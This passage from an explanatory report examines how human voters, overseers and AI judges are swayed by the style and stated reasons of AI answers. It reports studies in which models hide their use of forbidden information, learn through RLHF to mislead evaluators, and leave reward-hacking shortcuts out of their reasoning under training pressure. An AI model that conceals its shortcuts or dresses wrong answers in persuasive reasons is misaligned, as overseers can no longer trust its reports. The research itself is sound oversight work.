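Some other corrections are easier to defend because they remove influences that have no bearing on an answer's quality. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began to use votes from conversations that had started with a single model. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so the operators added a term to correct for each bias. The site stopped using style control in its ranking of search tools in August 2025, because style had different effects there.

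### Tone, doubt and agreement

In April 2025 the operators extended their analysis to emotional tone, using a language model to label it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Controlling for tone, emoji and formatting lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7. But the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length, so other differences between the answers probably account for much of the 64%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. A later copy of the post, Arena's *Sentiment Control*, suggests that this is because some users ask for insults, with requests such as "Roast me".

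In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined confidence separately from cheerfulness in 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena. A language model judged which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, and the researchers compared these judgements with the human votes. Their score multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the answers differed in the trait. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means voters tended to favour the trait.

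| Trait | Score |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident | 0.10 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |

Confidence therefore predicted votes about as well as factual correctness did, though a language model judged correctness and may have missed errors. The scores are simple associations, so confident answers may have won partly because they were right more often. The score for admitting uncertainty is small but negative, so a model whose rationale faithfully reports that it is partly guessing will probably lose some votes for doing so.

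Expertise reduced these preferences without removing them. In another dataset, the score for verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts. Findeis and colleagues also compared the experimental Llama 4 Maverick with Meta's public release. The experimental version was more verbose (0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95) on almost every prompt. Anyone who chose Llama 4 Maverick for its leaderboard rank would have got the public version, which had a very different style.

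An answer can also win votes by agreeing with the user. This is often reasonable because users are often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates claims that deserve agreement from those that don't. A language model graded both answers in 12,759 Chatbot Arena comparisons. The winner was more agreeable in 28.4% of them, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in the rest.

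For correct factual claims, the gap was 14.2 points, which is not a concern. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, it was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture diverse values in five countries, the gap for such invalid claims was −2.3 points, so people slightly preferred answers that agreed less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate. This seems right as a summary, but the average doesn't show the cases that matter most. A user who has a mistaken view of a quarrel will find reasons for that view plausible, and may reward the model for giving them.

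*ELEPHANT* (2025) found a more limited effect in 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Someone who is upset may reasonably want validation, so this result alone doesn't show that people reward bad advice.

### Does style deserve votes?

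Removing the influence of style makes sense only if style is a distraction. One can argue that a model deserves the extra votes it gets for writing clearly, because headings help readers find what they need, longer answers may be more complete, and a good explanation has to be readable.

The most detailed evidence comes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes in French. They measured each feature in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the feature typically varies. An answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival in bold text had 11.0% better odds of winning. The odds were 8.3% better for length and 16.8% better for a more varied vocabulary. These effects are small, since 11.0% better odds raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 52.6%. Together,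 though, the style features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell 48.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that removing the influence of style from the ranking did not bring it closer to independent tests of ability, which it should have done if style were only a distraction. Among the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, the original ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. Controlling for formatting gave 0.70, and controlling for every feature gave 0.64. These differences are within the margin of error, so the original ranking may not be better, but the results give an overseer no reason to assume that the adjusted ranking is more accurate.

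Two other results are consistent with style having some real value. Extra length improved an answer's odds of winning a vote by 44.6% when the answers were short but by only 6.3% when they were already long, as one would expect if readers want a complete answer and lose interest after that. Zilinskas and colleagues also cite a review of 103 studies on teaching materials, in which cues such as headings and emphasis improved learning on average.

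Bold text improved the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one question, but by only 3.1% after a longer conversation. The effect of vocabulary hardly changed. Voters may rely on bold text when they know little else about the models, though people who continue a conversation may differ from those who stop. The platform's paper, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some users may not read both answers carefully before voting.

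*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data analysis site where people compared two complete analyses of their own data and could tick reasons for their choice. The most common reason was "More complete". Analyses with more figures and tables won more often, even after the researchers accounted for which model had produced them. Charts are useful in an analysis, but it is also much easier to see that a report has more of them than to check whether its calculations are right, and the ticked reasons don't show how much checking people did.

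Length mattered very little in *SocialArena* (2026), where models played roles in social situations. The longer answer won only 51.05% of the time. The judges had to follow detailed criteria and justify every preference, which may have made them more careful. However, the answers were short and their median difference in length was three tokens (words or parts of words), so the judges had little extra length to reward.

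A layout that makes each step easy to check helps an overseer find mistakes, while a confident tone can hide them. A coefficient for length does not separate useful reasons from padding, and none of these analyses estimates a separate coefficient for explanations. The French study also left out hidden reasoning traces. A site could measure the effect of explanations by showing some voters an answer with its explanation and others the same answer without it. Both LMSYS and the French researchers want randomised experiments on presentation, which could include this one.

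Since June 2026, Arena's ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, has been based on votes and on other signs, such as whether people download the files an agent produces or ask it to try again. In October, Arena added an index of failures that includes unauthorised actions and deceptive claims about finished work.

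## What choosing by stated reasons selects for

Voters reward length and confidence, and one-sided justifications make people accept more answers of every kind. Even so, choosing models by their reasons won't necessarily produce persuasive models that reason badly. The result depends on how persuasiveness correlates with correct reasoning among the available models. An overseer can give persuasiveness far more weight than correctness and still pick a model that reasons better than average.

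### Picking the best of ten

Give each model two scores, Q for how correct its reasoning is and P for how persuasive its rationales are. Both count standard deviations above or below the average model. The overseer sees neither score directly, and forms an impression of quality, J, that mixes the two with some luck:

J = aQ + bP + noise

In this equation, the overseer gives weight a to correct reasoning and weight b to persuasiveness. Comparison sites fit a similar equation to votes, with length and formatting in place of persuasiveness.

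The overseer looks at n models and picks the one with the highest J. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner's J is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. A model whose J is one unit above average has a Q that is, on average, Cov(J, Q)/Var(J) above average. Multiplying this by the winner's lead in J, which is m × sd(J), gives

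average gain in Q = m × Cov(J, Q) / sd(J)

The gain in P has the same form. If r is the correlation between Q and P, then Cov(J, Q) = a + br and Cov(J, P) = b + ar.

An overseer who cares much more about persuasion might have a = 0.3, b = 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.27. If Q and P are unrelated, the variance of J is 0.09 + 0.64 + 0.27 = 1. Picking the best of ten by J raises Q by 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations and P by 0.8 × 1.54 = 1.23. A model with these scores reasons better than about 68% of models and is more persuasive than about 89%. An overseer who could see Q would have raised it by 1.54, so the weight on persuasion prevented most of the possible improvement in reasoning but did not make reasoning worse.

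If the more persuasive models tend to reason worse, with r = −0.5, Cov(J, Q) becomes 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 and sd(J) falls to 0.87. The same overseer, with the same weights, then picks a model whose Q is 0.18 below average.

### When the choice does harm

The choice lowers Q when a + br is negative, which means

r < −a/b

The limit for this overseer is −0.375. Since a correlation can't go below −1, an overseer who gives correctness at least as much weight as persuasion never does harm this way.

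Neither the number of models nor the noise appears in the condition, so two obvious remedies fail. Looking at more models makes a harmful choice more harmful, because m grows. Asking more readers, or reading more answers, removes noise but leaves the weights as they were:

| Picking the best of ten | Change in correct reasoning (Q) | Change in persuasiveness (P) |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | +0.97 | +1.31 |
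| r = 0 | +0.46 | +1.23 |
| r = 0, no noise | +0.54 | +1.44 |
| r = −0.5 | −0.18 | +1.15 |
| r = −0.5, no noise | −0.22 | +1.43 |

Getting better at recognising correct reasoning does help. With r = −0.5, raising a from 0.3 to 0.5 turns the loss of 0.18 into a gain of 0.18.

These weights are invented, and the correlation in real markets is uncertain, though it is probably not very negative among the models that people commonly compare. In the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, the ranking correlated at 0.72 with an index of ability. If the index is a fair proxy for Q, picking the top model of ten by votes would raise ability by about 0.72 × 1.54 = 1.1 standard deviations. But those 38 models ranged from weak to strong, and voters saw whole answers, including whether they were right.

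Choosing from a shortlist is more dangerous. Suppose ten models are tied on a leaderboard whose score gives Q and P equal weight (0.6 each, with a noise variance of 0.28). If two models have the same score and one is more persuasive, the other is probably better at reasoning. Even if Q and P are unrelated across all models, their correlation among the tied models is −0.56, well past the limit. An overseer who breaks the tie by reading rationales, with the weights used above, loses about 0.20 standard deviations of Q. People often turn to the reasons when scores are tied.

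The same calculation works for faithfulness. Readers can hardly detect it, so it has no weight in J, but selection still changes it through its correlations with Q and P. Suppose that models with more faithful rationales reason slightly better (a correlation of 0.2) but are slightly less persuasive (−0.2), because they sometimes give reasons people dislike. The second assumption fits Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment, in which almost all the law students refused to deploy a model when they could see that it used race. If Q and P are uncorrelated, picking the best of ten changes faithfulness by 1.54 × (0.3 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2), a loss of 0.15. In this example, the overseer gets better reasoning but less faithful rationales.

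### Sixteen answers and a forbidden solution

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested a model in situations where a faithful rationale would put the model at a disadvantage. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, 254 multiple-choice algebra problems. Each prompt included a "math book" containing the solution to that problem and an instruction not to use the book's solutions. In a second task, the model chose between "he" and "she", or a similar pair, for a person with a stated occupation, such as a toolmaker, and was instructed not to rely on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs.

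The judge was a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human rater. For each question, the language model wrote 16 answers with step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection with N = 16). This method selects among answers from one model, not among models, but the arithmetic is the same, and the judge, like a human overseer, can read only the text.

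To find out how much the forbidden information mattered, the researchers also repeated the experiment after replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, and the occupation with a neutral word such as "person".

| | One random answer | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra: correct, solution available | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Algebra: correct, solution removed | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Algebra: admits using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
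| Pronouns: stereotyped, occupation given | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped, occupation removed | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Pronouns: admits using a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

Selection made the algebra answers much more accurate but no more likely to admit having the solution. The share that admitted it fell from 2.7% to 1.7%, a difference of about three answers in 254. That is within the variation between runs, although the share also fell with a second judge and with a smaller Llama model. Most of the failure to admit it was present before selection, since having the solution raised the accuracy of the unselected answers by 18.8 points, yet hardly any of them mentioned it.

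Some of the improvement came from better reasoning, since selection still raised accuracy from 56.4% to 78.6% when the solution was removed. Selection cut errors by about half without the solution and by about three quarters with it. An overseer who saw only the 93.6% accuracy could not have told how much of it came from copying, and would have overestimated the model's accuracy on new problems.

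The pronoun task is a clearer case of selecting for the wrong thing. Selection raised the share of stereotyped answers by 15.7 points when the occupation was included, but by only 2.4 points when it wasn't. Admissions also rose by 7 points, but they are hard to count in this task. The language model's count matched a human check on 79% of the answers, compared with 95% for algebra.

The judge's scores explain the pattern. It scored correct algebra answers higher than wrong ones. Among the correct answers, it marked down those that admitted using the solution, but only when the prompt included the instruction not to use it. That penalty is reasonable for enforcing the instruction, but the judge could only penalise violations that the model wrote down, so the highest scores went to correct answers that did not mention using the solution.

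### Letting the judge see a test

Ferreira and colleagues proposed a fix that gives the judge information about what produced the answer. After the model answers, they remove the solution from the prompt and have the model answer again. If the answer changes, the solution probably influenced the first answer, so they add a sentence to that answer before the judge scores it: "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The judge needs no further training.

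They tried two rules for adding the sentence. The simpler rule adds it whenever the two answers differ. The other uses more information and adds it only if the first answer is correct and the second isn't, or, in the pronoun task, if only the first is stereotyped.

In the algebra task, lower accuracy is better because the aim is to stop rewarding copied answers. With the better-informed rule, the accuracy of the best of 16 fell from 93.6% to 87.5%, closing 41% of the gap to the 78.6% that the model achieved with no solution to copy. The simpler rule closed only 9% of the gap. In the pronoun task, the better-informed rule closed 71% of the gap and the simpler rule closed 32%. With the smaller Llama model, results for the better-informed rule were similar (65% and 75% on the two tasks), while the simpler rule closed only 15% and 4%.

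To check whether the sentence worked just by sounding bad, the researchers also tried adding it to every answer, which had almost no effect. The benefit therefore came from telling the judge *which* answers had depended on the forbidden information.

The simpler rule is weaker, probably because it flags too much. The model picks its words partly at random, so its answer can change even if the solution had no influence, and the rule also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another. The better-informed rule avoids much of this, but it needs the right answers, which an overseer choosing a model for new cases won't have. Both rules require someone to suspect a particular cue and remove it. A hospital could do this for the metal marker on an X-ray only after someone had noticed the marker.

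The repair also doesn't reward honesty, because an answer that already admits using the solution gets the same extra sentence as one that conceals it. So the selected algebra answers admitted using the solution about as rarely as before, with admission rates of 1.8% and 2.2%. The repair reduced the number of misleading rationales by choosing answers that had less to conceal. This helps, but a judge who wanted faithful rationales would also have to score answers that admit using the solution above those that conceal it.

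### Using the judge for training

Best-of-N doesn't change the model, but a developer can also use the judge's scores to train it to produce high-scoring answers more often. Ferreira and colleagues did this with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each training question, they took the answers the judge scored highest and lowest out of ten, then trained the model to make the highest-scoring one more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

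A rationale counted as unfaithful if it did not mention the forbidden information and the answer was correct (or stereotyped) only when that information was available. The table gives the share of unfaithful rationales when the model writes its most probable answer. The two judges were reward models of different sizes.

| Training | Algebra, small judge | Algebra, large judge | Pronouns, small judge | Pronouns, large judge |
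|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.8% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Judge saw only the text | 25.7% | 27.2% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Simpler rule | 24.5% | 28.3% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Better-informed rule | 22.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 12.3% |

Training on the small judge's preferences made almost no difference in either task, while training on the large judge's preferences clearly increased unfaithful rationales about pronouns. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that a stronger reward model solves the problem. The increase on algebra was larger when the researchers let the model answer 16 times and took a majority vote, from 27.2% to about 34% with either judge. The repair helped a lot with pronouns and a little with algebra.

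In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what this kind of training does to human readers. They looked at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant. The developer collects human ratings, trains a reward model to imitate them, and then trains the language model to score well with the reward model.

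In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one that imitated people who had judged such arguments and one that imitated votes from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a model wrote short programs and was rewarded if a program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study also relied on a few simple tests.

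Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program judged the outputs without knowing whether they came from before or after the training. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. False acceptance is the share of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

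| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. On the reading task with the first reward, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two answers.

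Reading the outputs showed how this happened. Before training, the model often argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were consistent, and the invented evidence was relevant and sometimes included statistics. Experiments by Park's and Kim's teams showed that contradictions are among the flaws people catch most easily, so training had removed one of the best clues that an answer was wrong. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate, labelled parts and more tangled logic, and wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. The students accepted one that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but not the earlier model's attempt at the same problem, which passed 58.3%.

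The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after the training, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people can't account for the result. The students didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. When the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead, the models did become more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the fault was in what the reward measured.

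The readers, though, had only three minutes per passage, which meant reading at about five times normal speed, so they had to rely on the model's argument and quotations. With an hour each they would surely have accepted fewer wrong answers, but the experiment didn't measure how many fewer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the evaluators' ability and studied only two kinds of task. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and are now several generations old. The programming result provides little evidence about rationales, because a program isn't a reason. The reading result is the relevant one, and it shows a large effect from ordinary training with an ordinary reward.

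The researchers also could not find the wrong outputs with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these models it was little better than guessing.

### Pressure on the reasoning itself

Training can also put pressure directly on a reasoning trace. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, examines how this affected reward hacking in a small training run. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the task properly.

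Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure counts words, and it exaggerates how much the model stopped disclosing its shortcuts. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start, the signs in the solutions suggest there would be 126 at the end. Undisclosed shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, about a fourfold increase, while disclosed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in far fewer words.

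The run was not part of any production model. In a similar run, Google excluded the reasoning from the scoring, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. It is less clear that this pressure caused the increase in shortcuts, since models often find more of them as training goes on.

If an overseer chose between the models from the start and end of this run by reading their reasoning, the later model would look much better behaved. It made 61% fewer references to shortcuts, even though it took more of them. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that training on the reasons can lead someone to choose the wrong model.

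Anthropic, like Google, has put pressure on reasoning traces during training. Redwood Research, a safety research group, discusses several accidents of this kind in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) The group worries that people may miss misbehaviour, or see it and wrongly take it for an accident because the trace contains no sign of intent. A developer who uses one model's traces to start training the next could also pass the problem on. Redwood Research adds, however, that Anthropic's own claims about risk did not rely much on reading traces.

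Models may differ in how easily this happens. Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a benchmark of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. A model with more control could presumably learn more quickly to leave out whatever a judge dislikes.

### One choice and thousands of small ones

A hospital that picks one of ten finished models is in a much better position than a developer who trains a model against a judge, because the hospital can only choose among models that already exist. With the weights used earlier and no correlation between Q and P, it would have to choose from more than 6,000 models to gain three standard deviations of persuasiveness. Training can move a model that far because it makes many small changes in the same direction, each building on the last.

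While the hospital makes its choice, a, b and r stay fixed, but training can also change these values. Training rewards a model for whatever the judge mistakes for quality, so the clues the judge relied on gradually stop working. This lowers a, as happened when the arguments in the reading task stopped contradicting themselves. If wrong answers gain more persuasiveness than right ones, r falls as well. The condition r < −a/b may therefore start to hold during training even if it didn't at the beginning.

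Choosing repeatedly lies somewhere in between. Suppose a company builds each year's ten candidates around last year's winner, with as much variation among them as before. If correct reasoning (Q) and persuasiveness (P) are unrelated, Q rises by 2.3 standard deviations and P by 6.2 over five rounds. If their correlation is −0.5, Q falls by 0.9 over the five rounds, too little in any one round to look alarming. Companies do something similar when they adjust their next model to match what wins on a leaderboard, even if they use no reward model.

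The hospital's advantage also depends on how the candidates were trained. If a developer trained a model on the judgments of people or programs with the same weaknesses as the hospital's own readers, the model can mislead those readers too. The readers in the second reading experiment had never seen the model before, but its training on Chatbot Arena votes was enough to mislead them. So an overseer who plans to compare reasoning traces should ask each developer whether it scored traces at any point in training. If only one developer did, a cleaner trace from its model is no reason to prefer that model.

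A truthful "no" doesn't settle the matter. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that rewarding only results can encourage a model to reason its way around a rule. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns 10 points and a monitor catches it one time in five, for a penalty of 20. On average the shortcut is worth 6 points, so training will favour it whenever the permitted route earns less. Training will also favour any reasoning that leads the model to take the shortcut, such as an explanation of why the rule doesn't apply this time, even though nobody scored the reasoning itself.

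## Automated judges that read explanations

Language models now do much of the judging that people used to do. They grade benchmark answers and, as reward models, determine which answers another model learns to imitate. A program can read thousands of explanations without tiring or rushing, so it might be harder to mislead than a person. The experiments below mostly measure how such judges rate single answers or explanations, but one also uses the ratings to rank models.

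### The same answer with and without a reason

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and an answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The judges had no answer key, so they had to check the answer against the image. The 180 questions were about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini had answered all of them and got 96 wrong.

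The researchers kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation. It was either an ordinary justification written after the answer, the reasoning trace that had produced the answer, or a deliberately persuasive rewrite of that trace. The two controls were an empty explanation that would fit any question and a reasoning trace from a different question.

The table gives averages over the 14 judges. The last two columns show how the criterion (lower means more willing to accept) and discriminability changed compared with no explanation.

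| Explanation | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | | |
| Ordinary justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Reasoning trace | 88.3% | 71.4% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive text | 87.4% | 70.1% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty text | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Trace from another question | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

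Ordinary justifications reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points, reasoning traces by 13.8, and persuasive text by 12.5. The more rhetorical versions reduced it no more than the plainer ones. The judges became more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, with no clear change in how well they told the two apart. The margins of error on d′, which measures that ability, are wide enough to allow a modest benefit or a modest harm.

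Accuracy reflected little of this change, falling only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate even though the share of wrong answers it rejected fell by 8 to 10 percentage points.

The explanations also overturned confident verdicts. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", it accepted 36–39% when they came with a plausible explanation and 10% with the empty text.

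The controls help to explain this. Empty text made judges slightly stricter, so they don't accept more answers merely because an explanation is present. A trace from another question made all 14 judges much stricter, and on average they rejected more than half of the right answers. The judges evidently treat an explanation's fit with the answer as evidence of whether the answer is right. But a model can make an explanation fit a wrong answer just as well as a right one.

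Judges were somewhat harder to mislead when they knew the answer. On 70 easier questions, which they answered with 93.2% accuracy on their own, they rejected 83.7% of deliberately wrong answers shown without an explanation and about 77% of those shown with a persuasive one.

People reacted to the explanations of the invented AI Theta in much the same way, but in the exam study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised acceptance only for right answers. The difference may come from the tasks. Readers can check the steps in a physics trace on the page, but they need the picture to check a trace that describes one.

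With automated judges, as with human ones, a model can make up for many wrong answers by giving reasons when its rivals give none. At the average rates in the table, judges would accept 76.7% of answers from a model that is always right but gives no reasons, and 76.8% from one that is right only 38% of the time but gives ordinary justifications.

### Two exceptions and five remedies

Two judges did not become more willing to accept answers when shown an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 63.5–67.7% with a plausible one. Its criterion rose by about the same small amount for plausible explanations as for empty text, so the content of the explanation made little difference. It also reacted less than any other judge to traces from other questions.

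GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 28.1% of wrong answers shown without an explanation and 34.4–39.3% of those shown with one. Explanations made it better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but so did empty text, so the content of the explanations can't account for all of the improvement. The improvement also may not hold on other questions. On a second set, about everyday photographs, Luna's rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with ordinary justifications. Each judge saw only about 100 wrong answers per set, so changes of a few points could be chance.

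When shown no explanation, GPT-5.4 mini rejected 17.7% of wrong answers, the fewest of any judge, and it had written those answers itself. In a smaller test with answers from Gemini 3 Flash, it rejected 28.0% of the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Flash also rejected fewer of its own wrong answers (31.2%) than of GPT-5.4 mini's (40.6%). This would be expected if a model that misreads a picture when answering misreads it again when judging, although the smaller test had only 50 wrong answers.

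Cai and colleagues tried five remedies on ten of the judges. Each remedy was a single sentence added to the judge's instructions. The table shows how well they worked against persuasive explanations.

| Instruction to the judge | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no remedy | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
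| Answer the question yourself first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The researchers report that the best remedy raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25%, which is a relative figure. The rejection rate rose by 6 percentage points, a little over a third of the drop the explanations had caused.

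The best remedy also seems to work mainly by making judges stricter. It raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate from 25.8% to 48.5% for wrong answers and from 9.8% to 24.8% for right ones. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, of 0.64 both before and after.

Having the judge reason before its verdict didn't solve the problem either. For six open models, ordinary justifications raised the average rating of wrong answers by 14.1 points on a 0–100 scale when the judge answered at once, and by 11.5 when it reasoned first. But reasoning first also raised the ratings of wrong answers without an explanation, from 55.5 to 61.9, so wrong answers with a justification were rated higher than when the judge answered at once. A strong judge that reasons at length might do better, since these open models were fairly small and the commercial judges ran at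 their lowest reasoning settings.

Presentation had a larger effect. Ordinary justifications raised the ratings of wrong answers by 14.1 points when the answer and its explanation were separate, and by 22.7 points when the researchers merged them into one reply, as chatbots usually do.

Pointing to the evidence also made judges more lenient. On the everyday photographs, twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with an ordinary justification. They rejected only 50.3% when the justification came with a red box around the object named in the answer. Doctors in the X-ray study handled wrong advice better when the text came with a map, but those explanations varied in quality, and the doctors could notice the differences. The red box always marked the named object, so it looked equally convincing for right and wrong answers.

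### Stricter judges can look like better ones

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about strong judges in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They showed judges 500 answers to factual questions, with or without the reasoning trace that led to each one. The answers came from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and only 23.2% were correct. When they saw the traces, weak judges accepted far more answers, while some strong judges judged more accurately.

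The published rates are enough to calculate d′ for each judge. Each cell gives the figure without the trace, then with it.

| Judge | Agreed with the truth | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 1.88 → 1.59 |

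The strong judges became stricter, which raised their accuracy because about three quarters of the answers were wrong. A judge that rejected every answer would have been correct 76.8% of the time. After seeing the traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected many more wrong answers, but the share of right answers it rejected also rose, from about one in ten to more than four in ten. Its d′ did not improve, and the apparent fall is within the margin of error. On a set of mostly right answers, the same change would have lowered its accuracy.

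All the judges, even the strong ones, accepted more answers, including wrong ones, when the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces look well structured even when they lead to a wrong answer. An overseer who compares two models with an automated judge may therefore favor the model whose traces look better structured, even if its answers are no better.

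In another test, the researchers added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of the traces, such as one on how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%, although 44.8% of the answers in this set were right. When the same sentences came at the end, GPT-4o still accepted 39.2%. As with the traces from other questions, the judges were more likely to reject an answer when the text fit it badly. None of these judges reasoned before giving a verdict.

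### True reasons that don't help

The judges discussed so far had to decide whether an answer was right. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asked judges about explanations, in a setting where a true reason can be useless. For example, a family applies for public housing in the United States, but it has too many assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone bars it. A language model explains that the family's assets are over the limit. This is true, and it faithfully reports a rule that produced the denial. But if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be denied again because of the home.

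Arunkumar calls an explanation valid for recourse if some change to the facts it cites could reverse the decision while the person still asks for the same thing. Let R₁, R₂, … be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a denial, leaving out facts about what the person is asking for. Let C be the facts that the explanation cites and the person could change. Then the explanation passes if and only if

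C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i.

An explanation has to cite at least one fact from every independent reason. In the family's case, R₁ contains the assets and R₂ contains the home, so an explanation that cites only the assets fails.

The study covered 20 language models and seven sets of rules for software permissions and American benefits such as food assistance and student aid. Because the rules are exact, a program could calculate which explanations passed. Three models each judged 2,800 explanations, all of denials with more than one possible reason. They saw the case and the rules, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the stated reasons were true, whether changing only those facts would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. The table shows how well each rating separated explanations that passed from those that failed, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

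| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would changing them work? | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The judges rated 84–89% of the explanations 4 or 5 for giving true reasons. Most of these ratings were probably fair, since most explanations named a real reason. But the ratings give an overseer almost no information about whether an explanation is useful. An exact check of whether each explanation named a real reason was no better at identifying useful explanations (AUC 0.49).

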